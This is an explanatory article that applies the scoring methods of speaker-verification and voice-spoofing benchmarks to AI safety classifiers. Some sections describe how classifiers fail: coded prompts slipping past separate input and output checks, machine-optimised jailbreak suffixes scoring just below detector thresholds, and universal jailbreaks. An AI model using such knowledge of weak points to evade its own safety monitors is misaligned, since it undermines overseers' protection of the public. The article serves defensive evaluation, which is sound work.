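# What speaker verification benchmarks teach about measuring AI safety classifiers at deployment scale

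## What do a voice check and a safety classifier have in common?

Speaker verification software decides whether a voice belongs to a particular person. A bank can use it to check callers who claim to be customers, and an investigator can use it to search recordings for one speaker. Because other software can imitate voices, speaker verification also needs a spoofing countermeasure, a detector that separates genuine speech from replayed, synthetic or converted speech. AI safety classifiers do a similar job on text. They examine exchanges between people and a language model and flag the ones that would give somebody dangerous help, such as instructions for a chemical weapon.

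A voice check and a safety classifier both turn evidence into a score and act when the score passes a threshold. Both can miss what they are meant to detect or raise false alarms, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Speech researchers have tested their detectors publicly since 1996, and they had to work out how to score a detector when the event it looks for is rare and attackers keep changing. Developers of safety classifiers now have the same problem across millions of conversations.

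### How the detectors work

Verification starts with enrolment, when the system receives a sample of the person's speech. Later it receives a new recording and compares the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the oldest public tests of this technology. The plan for its 2024 evaluation (NIST, 2024) allowed one or three enrolment samples of roughly 10, 30 or 60 seconds each, and test recordings of 5 to 60 seconds. For every comparison, the system had to return a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the person is the speaker than if someone else is.

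Several kinds of software can imitate a voice. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, distinguish text-to-speech, which turns writing into speech, from voice conversion, which keeps the words of a recording and changes the speaker. Voice cloning adds a profile of a specific person to a text-to-speech system, and recent systems need only a few seconds of that person's audio. In 2019 fraudsters used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to extract $243,000 from a British energy company. People are unreliable at detecting these imitations. In one large experiment that Sun and colleagues describe, listeners spotted fakes about 73% of the time; in another, with clones from a commercial product, they judged correctly whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time. *ASVspoof 5* (2026) goes further, stating that listeners can no longer tell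 the best synthetic speech from real speech.

Speaker verification alone cannot reliably detect cloned voices, because a good clone resembles its victim in the features the system measures. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) tested an ordinary verification system against both human impostors and fake voices. Its error rate was 5% for the human impostors and much higher for the fakes. A separate countermeasure therefore looks for signs that the speech is artificial, regardless of whose voice it is.

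The best-documented safety classifiers for text come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes it, and the system stops the answer once a score passes the limit.

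Checking prompts and answers separately leaves a gap, because a user can set up a code in the prompt, and the coded answer then looks innocent when classified without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with its prompt. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers it replaced.

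A linear probe is a classifier that needs less computation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Google DeepMind has put related probes into its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained them to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks.

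Some safety classifiers are ordinary language models that reply "safe" or "unsafe" without giving a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of such a classifier for Taiwanese usage, uses the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its reply as the score. Without a score, a detector has one fixed balance between false positives and false negatives, and nobody can adjust it or draw the curve that shows the alternatives.

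### Two errors and a threshold

A trial is one test case for a detector, such as a pair of voice samples, one utterance, or one exchange with a language model. The detector gives each trial a score and acts if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a safety classifier examines a million exchanges, 1,000 of which are harmful. The figures here are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
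|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of traffic that is harmful, here 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier fails to flag, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false-flag rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%. Because these rates have different denominators, a classifier that flags only one in a thousand harmless exchanges can still be wrong in more than half of its flags.

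Another measure is the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. In the table it is 0.19%, nearly twice the false-flag rate. People easily confuse the two. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system had a flag rate of 0.05% on a month of real traffic, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, gives the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference is small if harmful queries are extremely rare, but measuring a false-flag rate requires somebody to establish which exchanges were harmless, not just count flags.

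With a higher threshold, the same classifier might flag 700 of the harmful exchanges and 200 of the harmless ones, for a miss rate of 30% and a false-flag rate of 0.02%. Such a pair of error rates is called an operating point. Changing the threshold changes the operating point but doesn't make the classifier better or worse. Comparing two classifiers by miss rate alone therefore means little unless both have the same false-flag rate.

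### The DET curve

Each threshold gives a detector one operating point, and plotting the points for all thresholds gives a curve. The older way to draw it is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the correct-detection rate on the vertical. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. On linear axes, however, the curves of all good detectors crowd into the upper left corner. The gap between false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% takes up less than a hundredth of the axis, but for the owner of a large service it means a tenfold difference in complaints.

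*The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) proposed the detection error trade-off (DET) curve, which NIST adopted as its standard plot. It makes two changes. Both axes show error rates, so better detectors lie towards the lower left. Both axes also use the normal deviate scale, which places each error rate at the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of the area lies. An error rate of 50% sits at 0, 10% at −1.28, 1% at −2.33 and 0.1% at −3.09. On this scale, the step from 1% down to 0.1% is more than half as long as the step from 50% down to 10%.

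The choice of a bell curve has a reason behind it. Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution with mean u₀, the scores of harmful ones follow another with a higher mean u₁, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at c, the miss rate is the part of the harmful distribution below c, and the false-flag rate is the part of the harmless distribution above it. On the stretched scale the two errors have these positions:

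- miss rate: c − u₁
- false-flag rate: u₀ − c

The normal deviates of the two error rates sum to u₀ − u₁ wherever the threshold c lies. Moving c raises one by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so the curve is a straight line at 45 degrees, and its distance from the line of pure guessing depends only on the gap between the means, d = u₁ − u₀. The line tilts if the two distributions have different spreads, and it bends if the scores are not normal. Martin and colleagues found that the curves of real speech systems were close to straight over much of their range, and they used straightness as a visual check on the shape of the score distributions.

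The equal error rate (EER) is the point where the DET curve crosses the diagonal, where both error rates are the same. In the example above, it lies at −d/2 on both axes. A gap of 2 standard deviations gives an EER of about 16%, and a gap of 4 gives about 2.3%. The two rates seldom match exactly on a finite set of trials, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) averages them at the threshold where they are closest, as is usual.

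An EER describes performance at a threshold where few safety classifiers operate. Suppose the detector with a gap of 4 and an EER of 2.3% has its threshold raised until the false-flag rate is 0.05%. On the normal-deviate scale, that rate is −3.29, so the miss rate is −4 + 3.29 = −0.71, or about 24%. Martin and colleagues cut off their 1997 plots at 0.05%, a limit they said they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Cunningham and colleagues' system, which flags 0.05% of all traffic, operates at the edge of those plots or beyond it.

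Martin and colleagues also marked points on each curve. A star marked the error rates of the yes-or-no decisions that a system's builders had submitted, and a circle marked the point with the lowest detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates. The closer the star was to the circle, the better the builders had set their threshold. The plot has begun to appear in AI evaluation. *Gate AI* (2026), a product benchmark of detectors for attacks on language models, draws a DET curve on the same stretched axes.

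### Two series of public tests

NIST has held its Speaker Recognition Evaluations since 1996. Participants receive recordings without the answers, run their systems on them and send back scores. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams from 26 sites took part that year. The recordings were phone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. The scoring assumed that the person sought is present in only 1% or 0.5% of trials, much as when an analyst searches many recordings for one voice. The 2024 evaluation was still the latest when Odyssey 2026's *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis* (2026) invited further study of its results.

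ASVspoof, the corresponding series for countermeasures, grew out of a session at the 2013 Interspeech conference and held its first challenge in 2015. The fifth edition, which Wang and colleagues describe, had 54 participating teams. Volunteers built 32 attacks for it. Eight went into the training data, eight others into the development data, and the remaining 16 appeared only in the final test, so no team could train on the attacks that decided its score.

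That final test, in the track for stand-alone countermeasures, contained 542,086 fake utterances and 138,688 genuine ones. About four fifths of the test was therefore fake, while the organisers' scoring formula assumed 5%. The mismatch is harmless because each error rate is calculated from one class only. Designers can include as many fakes as they need for a good measurement, then apply the assumed prevalence as a weight. Safety benchmarks can do the same with harmful exchanges, provided someone then supplies a realistic prevalence.

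### The words change sides

"Miss" and "false alarm" mean different things in each of these fields, so anyone applying a result from one to another has to translate the terms first.

| | NIST speaker evaluations | ASVspoof | Safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare event | The target speaker is present | The speech is fake | The exchange is harmful |
| Common case | Someone else is speaking | The speech is genuine | The exchange is harmless |
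| A high score favours | The target speaker | Genuine speech | Harm |
| The rare event goes undetected | Miss | False alarm | Miss (false negative) |
| The detector takes the common case for the rare event | False alarm | Miss | False flag (false positive) |

The NIST column lines up with the safety column. The rare target speaker corresponds to the harmful exchange, so a miss in one corresponds to a miss in the other. In ASVspoof the error terms are reversed because the target is genuine speech. A miss is a genuine utterance that the countermeasure rejected, and a false alarm is a fake that it accepted. A countermeasure with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore accepts one fake in twenty, which for a safety classifier would be a 5% miss rate.

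Both voice series call it a "miss" when a system fails to recognise what it is looking for. In NIST's series that is a target speaker, who is rare, while in ASVspoof it is genuine speech, which is the normal case. The ASVspoof track that combines verification with spoofing detection assumes that traffic is about 94% genuine customers, 1% ordinary impostors and 5% fakes.

Even researchers who study fake speech differ in their conventions. *Bona fide Cross Testing* follows safety usage in making fakes the positive class, so a false positive is a genuine recording mistaken for a fake. But it departs from safety usage by giving high scores to genuine speech. Papers on safety classifiers are more consistent. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that examine a model's written reasoning as well as its prompt and answer, defines the false-negative rate as the proportion of unsafe content classified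 as safe, which is the same as the miss rate in the table of counts.

### Where the comparison is weaker

The mathematics of speaker verification carries over completely to safety classifiers because it requires only two classes, a score and a threshold. However, three features of the safety problem make the results harder to interpret.

**Calling something harmful is a judgement, whereas a speaker's identity is a fact.** The Linguistic Data Consortium recruited the speakers it recorded for NIST's 2024 evaluation, so its files record who is talking. A label can still be wrong, but there is a correct answer. Whether speech is fake is a little less clear-cut. The ASVspoof organisers passed some genuine recordings through a neural codec, which compresses sound and rebuilds it with a neural network, and still counted them as genuine. That label rests on a convention, though a sensible one.

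What counts as harm is mostly a matter of convention. Sharma and colleagues define it through written rules, which permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. The developers can rewrite these rules when new dangers appear, and they regard this as a strength of the method. But a rewrite can also move an exchange from one class to the other, and so change the miss rate, while every score stays the same. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their system against hired attackers, a language model wrote a list of criteria for each forbidden question, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of them as an answer from an unprotected model. A stricter or looser fraction would have given a different number of successful attacks. In some cases, the text alone is not enough to decide whether a request is harmful. Kramár and colleagues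 chose to study cyberattacks partly because harmful requests look so much like the everyday requests of people who defend computers. An attacker and a defender can send the same sentence, and a single label cannot be right for both.

**Attackers of language models can retry, and they can share what works.** A login system can limit attempts. NIST's digital identity guidelines allow a biometric check five consecutive failures before it must impose delays, and 50 before it must shut down. Both limits double if the system also tests for fakes. The guidelines don't allow voice for this purpose, so the limits apply to faces and fingerprints, but a telephone bank could adopt them. The guidelines also require that the system accept no more than one ordinary impostor in 10,000. At that rate, 50 attempts give such an impostor about a 0.5% chance of getting in. If attempts were independent, a classifier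 that misses 10% of harmful requests would have a more than 99% chance of letting through at least one in 50 attempts.

Attack attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. This is a strong result for the defence, but a working prompt is text that anyone can copy. A cloned voice is harder to reuse because it is useful only against the person it imitates, although the cloning software spreads freely. Voice tests have moved some way towards adaptive attackers. For the fifth ASVspoof, volunteers tuned their fakes against stand-in detectors before submitting them, but the recordings were then fixed, so attackers could not respond to the systems under test.

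**Some misses do far more harm than others.** The voice series treat all errors of the same type as equally serious. ASVspoof counts an accepted fake as ten times as serious as a rejected genuine utterance, and NIST in 2024 counted its two types of error as equally serious. This simplification is tolerable for a bank, since one wrongly accepted caller endangers one account. Sharma and colleagues are most concerned about the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field and yields detailed answers. They argue that an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, and that scattered successes add little. The 100 misses in the table of counts might be 100 people who each got one vague answer, or one person with a universal jailbreak who got 100 detailed ones. The miss rate would be 10% in both cases.

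False positives also vary in how much harm they do, and many of them together can do more harm than any single miss. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their Gemini probes, they gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic unrelated to computer security.

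## Which number should summarise a classifier?

Detectors are hard to compare by two error rates at once, because one often misses less while another raises fewer false alarms. Evaluators therefore look for a single number to rank them by. Calculating the EER or the AUROC requires only the scores and the correct labels. Calculating detection cost also requires assumptions about how rare the event is and how bad each kind of error is.

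NIST's 1999 plan already used detection cost as the "formal evaluation measure". ASVspoof began with the equal error rate (EER) and moved to cost measures in stages. Both series accepted the extra assumptions that cost measures require because a detector with an excellent EER can be worse than no detector when the event it looks for is rare.

### From two error rates to one cost

At its lower threshold, the invented safety classifier from the table of counts missed 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged 999 harmless ones. At its higher threshold, it missed 300 and wrongly flagged 200. If both errors are equally bad, the higher threshold is better, with 500 errors against 1,099. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, the lower threshold is better, with a weighted total of 1,999 against 3,200. The lower threshold catches 200 more harmful exchanges but adds 799 false flags, so it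 is better if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false flag.

NIST's detection cost is this sum, expressed per trial:

detection cost = (cost of a miss × prior × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The prior times the miss rate is the share of all trials that end in a miss. The second product does the same for false alarms. With equal costs of 1, the lower threshold has a detection cost of 0.0011, which means little to most readers. NIST (2004) conceded that such values "often lack intuitive meaning" and divided them by the cost of the best policy that ignores the input altogether. There are only two such policies. Rejecting every trial costs the prior times the cost of a miss, and accepting every trial costs (1 − prior) times the cost of a false alarm. When the event is rare, rejecting everything is usually cheaper, and dividing by its cost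 gives:

normalised cost = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − prior) / prior

A perfect detector has a normalised cost of 0. A detector with a cost of 1.0 is no better than having no detector, and one with a higher cost is worse than none. β sets the weight of false alarms relative to misses, so at β = 99, one extra percentage point of false alarms is as bad as 99 extra percentage points of misses.

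| Threshold of the invented classifier | Miss rate | False-flag rate | Normalised cost, errors equally bad (β = 999) | Normalised cost, a miss ten times as bad (β = 99.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Higher | 30% | 0.02% | 0.50 | 0.32 |

A classifier that detects 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand can be worse than no classifier if harm is rare enough and a miss is no worse than a false flag. Hardly anyone believes that a miss is no worse when the material is dangerous, but the example shows how much a classifier's value depends on the relative harm of the two errors, which most papers never state.

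The formula needs a correction for very serious harms. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, if a miss were more than 999 times as bad as a false flag, β would fall below 1, and flagging everything would be the best strategy that ignores the input. That ratio is plausible for help with weapons of mass destruction, but such requests are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand, which raises β again.

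### Why a good EER can be a bad buy

In 2024 NIST used equal costs and priors of 0.01 and 0.005, which gave β values of 99 and 199. The official score was the average of the two normalised costs. Suppose a system with an EER of 2% runs at its EER threshold. At β = 99 its normalised cost is 0.02 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.0, twice that of ignoring the recordings. At β = 199 it is 4.0. With equal costs, the normalised cost at the EER threshold is the EER divided by the prior, so a system run there is better than ignoring the recordings only if its EER is smaller than the share of trials in which the target is present.

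The problem is the threshold. If the system's scores follow the two bell curves described earlier, with equal spread, the threshold that minimises cost for β = 99 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.08% and a miss rate of 17%, and the cost falls from 2.0 to 0.25. The EER is 2% in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the system in use is valuable or harmful. Whether real developers find the lower-cost threshold depends on calibration, which the next section covers.

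Using the EER also involves assumptions about how much each error matters. With these bell curves, the EER threshold minimises expected loss only if β = 1, for instance when half of all trials contain the target and both errors are equally bad. A benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts comes close to that condition, but no large chat service does.

A single score also depends on how it combines different kinds of test. In 2024 NIST divided the audio trials into eight groups, by the speaker's gender and by whether the two recordings matched in language and in source. It calculated the detection cost for each group and averaged the eight results, so that a large, easy group could not dominate the score. Such an average can still hide one group in which a system fails completely.

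### How NIST moved the target

NIST has changed the costs and priors in its evaluation plans several times. The last two columns of this table give the operating point with the lowest detection cost for the same hypothetical system, which has an EER of 2%.

| Evaluation | Cost of a miss / false alarm | Prior | β | Best false-alarm rate | Miss rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 and 2008 | 10 / 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.45% | 7% |
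| 2010, core test | 1 / 1 | 0.001 | 999 | 0.009% | 35% |
| 2012, average of two | 1 / 1 | 0.01 and 0.001 | 99 and 999 | 0.08% and 0.009% | 17% and 35% |
| 2016, 2018 (telephone) and 2024, average of two | 1 / 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 | 0.08% and 0.04% | 17% and 22% |
| 2018, audio from video | 1 / 1 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.28% | 9% |

NIST (2008) still used the values from 2004. NIST (2010) then cut the prior for the core test to a tenth of its previous value and stopped weighting misses more heavily than false alarms, which together raised β a hundredfold. The change suited searches of very large collections, where even a low false-alarm rate would make false alarms outnumber the few real matches. In *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* (2012), George Doddington, one of the inventors of the DET curve, called the region of few false alarms the one of interest for intelligence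 work.

*The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) reports that systems typically had their lowest detection cost under the new setting at false-alarm rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. Measuring rates that low took far more data, and NIST added an extended core test with 6.45 million trials, compared with 570,176 in the original.

The new parameters separated systems that could work with almost no false alarms from those that had only looked good under the old ones. SRI International, a research institute in California, scored its entry and each of its components under both sets of parameters. Scheffer, Ferrer and colleagues report in *The SRI NIST 2010 Speaker Recognition Evaluation System* that, on ordinary telephone speech, SRI's best combined system had a cost of 0.08 under the old parameters and 0.29 under the new ones. The cost of a component that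 recognised speakers by pitch, loudness and rhythm rose from 0.62 to 0.99, which means that on its own it was of some use at the old β of 9.9 but practically useless at the new β of 999.

Some rankings also reversed. One SRI component modelled the spectrum of the speech, and another used the adjustments that a speech recogniser makes to fit a new speaker. In trials that compared an interview with a telephone call, the spectral component had the lower detection cost under the old parameters (0.21 against 0.26) but the higher one under the new parameters (0.61 against 0.54). Their error curves crossed, so the better choice depended on how many false alarms the user could tolerate.

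Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, found lower false-alarm rates in many systems and suggested that the new measure had helped focus research on low false-alarm rates. This is plausible, since teams work on what the organisers score, but it doesn't rest on a controlled comparison.

NIST (2012) averaged the extreme setting with a milder one, to make the score more stable and to reward good scores over a wider range. NIST (2016) dropped the prior of 0.001 and adopted the pair of priors it was still using in 2024. NIST (2018) added a prior of 0.05 for the soundtracks of videos. The most obvious weakness of detection cost as a yardstick is that these parameters change, so a cost of 0.3 can describe very different systems in different years. In 2010, NIST also reported the minimum cost under the old parameters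 so that results could still be compared with those from earlier years.

### ASVspoof's slower change

The first ASVspoof challenge, in 2015, ranked countermeasures by EER. The organisers calculated the EER separately for each attack and averaged the results, which in effect gave every countermeasure a new threshold for each attack. A countermeasure in service has one threshold for all attacks, because its operators don't know in advance which attack it will face. In 2017 the organisers pooled all the scores and calculated one EER.

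From 2019, the main measure was a cost calculated for the countermeasure and the speaker verification system working together. The 2021 deepfake track, which had no verification system, still used the EER. Stand-alone countermeasures did not have a detection cost as their main measure until the fifth edition, in 2024.

ASVspoof's detection cost function gives false alarms much less weight than NIST's does. It assumes that 5% of trials are fakes and weights accepting a fake ten times as heavily as rejecting genuine speech, so β is only (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9 if the fake is treated as the event to detect. At this value, the threshold that minimises the detection cost is close to the EER threshold, and the two measures will usually rank systems similarly. A good ASVspoof score is therefore little evidence of how a detector would perform with a false-flag rate of 0.1% or less. NIST's parameters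 are a better starting point for developers of safety classifiers, who would then substitute their own error weights.

### High AUROC, few detections

Research on safety classifiers has mostly preferred threshold-free measures. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested what such a measure is worth for detectors of jailbreak prompts. They took four detectors that examine the inside of a language model:

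- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, the changes that training on the prompt would make to the model's weights.
- HiddenDetect looks in the activations for patterns associated with refusal.
- The fourth detector is a linear probe.

For comparison, they added a simple filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. They ran every detector on four open chat models against twelve families of published jailbreaks. They used prompts from real users to set the thresholds, aiming for false-flag rates of 1% and 5%. The results for Llama-3, one of the four models, were as follows.

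| Detector | Mean AUROC | Jailbreaks detected at the 1% setting | Jailbreaks detected at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

MTK had the highest mean AUROC in the study, at 0.962, but the linear probe had the highest mean detection at 1% among the four internal detectors, at 41.6%. Among the top three, the order by AUROC is exactly the reverse of the order by detection at 1%. Someone who chose by AUROC would have picked MTK and missed 83% of the jailbreaks at the stricter 1% setting.

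The perplexity filter's AUROC is not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, yet it detected almost as many jailbreaks as MTK at 1%. On another model, Llama-2, the filter detected 17.1% of jailbreaks and MTK detected 12.5%, even though the filter's AUROC was 0.574 and MTK's was 0.935. The filter misses fluent jailbreaks but gives very high scores to those that contain gibberish, and a strict threshold catches only jailbreaks with very high scores.

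These figures show that AUROC and detection at a low false-flag rate can disagree badly on the same data. They don't establish which detector is best. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted GradSafe and HiddenDetect to models that the originals were not set up for, and they warn against reading the table as a ranking. The chat models are also small and old by current standards.

A detector can rank attacks well and still detect few of them. The clearest case is SAA, a family of jailbreaks that attach a machine-optimised suffix to the request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family, so an SAA prompt scored above a random harmless prompt about 92% of the time. Yet with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, MTK detected only 0.2% of SAA prompts. This can happen if nearly all SAA prompts score higher than about 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%. If the scores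 of harmless and SAA prompts instead followed two bell curves of equal spread, the same AUROC would mean a detection rate of about 63% at that threshold.

The change can be abrupt. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11% of prompts from the same family, SAA, when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. All the published SAA prompts make the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built 850 prompts with different harmful requests and SAA suffixes. On Llama-3, MTK detected 0.7% of these, but 97% of the same prompts without the suffixes.

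In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% setting. This was still true of 9 combinations when SAA was excluded. A missed prompt does not always lead to a harmful answer, because the chat model may refuse or give a useless reply. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

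Even a 1% false-flag rate is high for a large service. At β = 99, false flags at that rate add 0.99 to the normalised cost, before counting any misses. None of the detectors in the study would be worth running under NIST's 2024 parameters if it flagged 1% of harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so false flags could add at most about 0.05 to its normalised cost at β = 99, and about 0.5 at β = 999.

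### When the score has only two values

Classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict have a different weakness at strict thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined one such classifier for text and images, using the probability of its verdict as the score. Almost all of the scores (99.8%) were practically 0 or 1. At a false-flag rate of 1%, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it detects.

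Once a classifier has written out its reasoning, the reasoning already determines the verdict, and the final probability no longer distinguishes a clear case from a doubtful one. Suppose 5% of harmless answers and most harmful ones score exactly 1. A threshold just below 1 flags all of that 5%, and a threshold at 1 flags nothing, so no threshold gives a false positive rate between 0 and 5%.

F1, the usual summary for such classifiers, would not have revealed the problem. It combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. On harmful answers, Na reports an F1 of 76.6 out of 100 for the reasoning classifier and 77.3 for Na's own classifier, which gives a graded score without reasoning. F1 describes performance at one threshold, usually the default, so two classifiers can have similar F1 scores but perform very differently at the threshold a service needs. Na tested only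 one reasoning classifier and designed the classifier it was compared with, but *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Na cites, found a similar loss.

F1's second defect is that it changes with the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test. The invented classifier at its lower threshold has an F1 of 0.95 on a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges. On the million exchanges with a prevalence of 0.1%, its F1 is 0.62, although both error rates are the same. Miss rates, false-flag rates and AUROC don't depend on the mix. Detection cost doesn't either, because the evaluator states the prevalence instead of taking it from the test.

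### The case for AUROC and EER

Researchers have good reasons to like threshold-free measures such as AUROC. Someone who publishes a new detection method doesn't know who will use it, how common harm will be in their traffic or how much a false flag will matter to them. A score that weights errors by invented values could look more practical than it is. AUROC also lets readers compare papers without agreeing on β, and it prevents developers from picking the β that makes their product look best.

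AUROC is also steadier than the detection rate at a fixed false-flag rate. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false flags on 500 harmless prompts, so a rate of 1% means five prompts. Lowering the threshold enough to flag 11 more of these prompts raises SAA detection on Llama-2 from 11% to 100%. A small change in the sample could therefore change the detection rate a lot, while the AUROC of 0.942 would barely change.

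Finally, AUROC helps to explain why a classifier fails. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of only 0.586 for SAA, so it could hardly tell these jailbreaks from harmless prompts, and no threshold would help. MTK ranked them well but scored them just below the cut-off. Because these faults need different repairs, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend keeping AUROC as a second measure.

The argument from easy comparison fails, however, in the cases where a comparison matters. If one detector has fewer misses than another at every false-flag rate, AUROC, EER and detection cost all rank it first. If the curves cross, as they did for SRI's components and for the jailbreak detectors, AUROC ranks the detectors by their average detection rate over all false-flag rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. False-flag rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. A detector that caught nothing at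 false-flag rates below 1% and everything above that would have an AUROC of 0.99, but a service that had to stay under 1% couldn't use it.

Leaving out the relative importance of misses and false flags still implies a weighting, and an odd one, because false-flag rates between 50% and 100% get half of the weight. Steadiness is an advantage, but when a measurement of the right quantity is noisy, it is better to collect more harmless test cases. These are cheap to collect, although reliable labels for them are not.

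### Stating a price

Many developers would rather not say how many wrongly blocked users are as bad as one dangerous answer. They can instead fix a false-flag rate and report the miss rate at that setting, as Tehabsim and colleagues do. This is easier to explain than a weighting of the two errors and needs no estimate of prevalence, but the choice of false-flag rate still implies a weighting.

Suppose again that a detector has an EER of 2% and bell-shaped scores, and that prevalence is 0.1%. Setting its threshold for a false-flag rate of 1% minimises the expected harm from errors only if a miss is as bad as about 330 false flags. For a false-flag rate of 0.05%, the ratio is about 6. If harmful exchanges are a hundred times rarer, both ratios are about a hundred times higher. A developer who could not defend the ratio implied by their threshold has probably chosen the wrong threshold.

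For a safety classifier, the most useful headline figure is the miss rate at a false-flag rate the service could sustain, which for a large service means well below 1%. Developers should report it for each family of attacks, since MTK's respectable average detection rate of 74% on Llama-3, at a 5% false-flag rate, included a family it almost entirely missed. Where someone has to choose between classifiers whose curves cross, developers should also report a normalised cost, along with β and the costs assumed in setting it. The prevalence of harm and the cost of a miss are known only roughly, so it makes sense to calculate the normalised cost for two or three values of β, as NIST has done since 2012, and check whether the same classifier does best each time.

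## How should the threshold be chosen?

Anyone who knows the correct labels can find the threshold with the lowest detection cost by trying every possible threshold. But a developer has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives, and learns only later, if ever, which exchanges were harmful. Speech researchers handle this by giving the score a definite meaning, so that the threshold can be calculated from the prevalence and the costs of errors. Many developers of safety classifiers instead set the threshold to flag a small, fixed share of ordinary traffic.

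### A score with a meaning

Suppose 5% of harmful exchanges get a certain score from a classifier, but only 0.05% of harmless ones do. The score is 100 times as probable if the exchange is harmful. This number is the likelihood ratio, and its natural logarithm, about 4.6, is the log-likelihood ratio. A log-likelihood ratio of 0 means the score is equally probable for harmful and harmless exchanges.

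An exchange with a high likelihood ratio can still be unlikely to be harmful if harmful exchanges are very rare. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the score are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds beforehand are 1 to 999. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on the costs. The expected loss from flagging the exchange is the probability that it is harmless times the cost of a false flag. The expected loss from letting it pass is the probability that it is harmful times the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when the odds of harm are greater than the cost of a false flag divided by the cost of a miss. Replacing the odds of harm with the likelihood ratio times the odds beforehand, and rearranging, gives the Bayes threshold:

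flag if likelihood ratio > (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss) × (1 − prior) / prior

The right-hand side is β, the weight on false alarms in the normalised cost. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with a miss ten times as bad as a false flag, β is 99.9 and the threshold on the logarithmic scale is 4.6. The exchange with a ratio of 100 is only just above the threshold. If harm became ten times rarer, the threshold would rise to 6.9, but the classifier would not need retraining.

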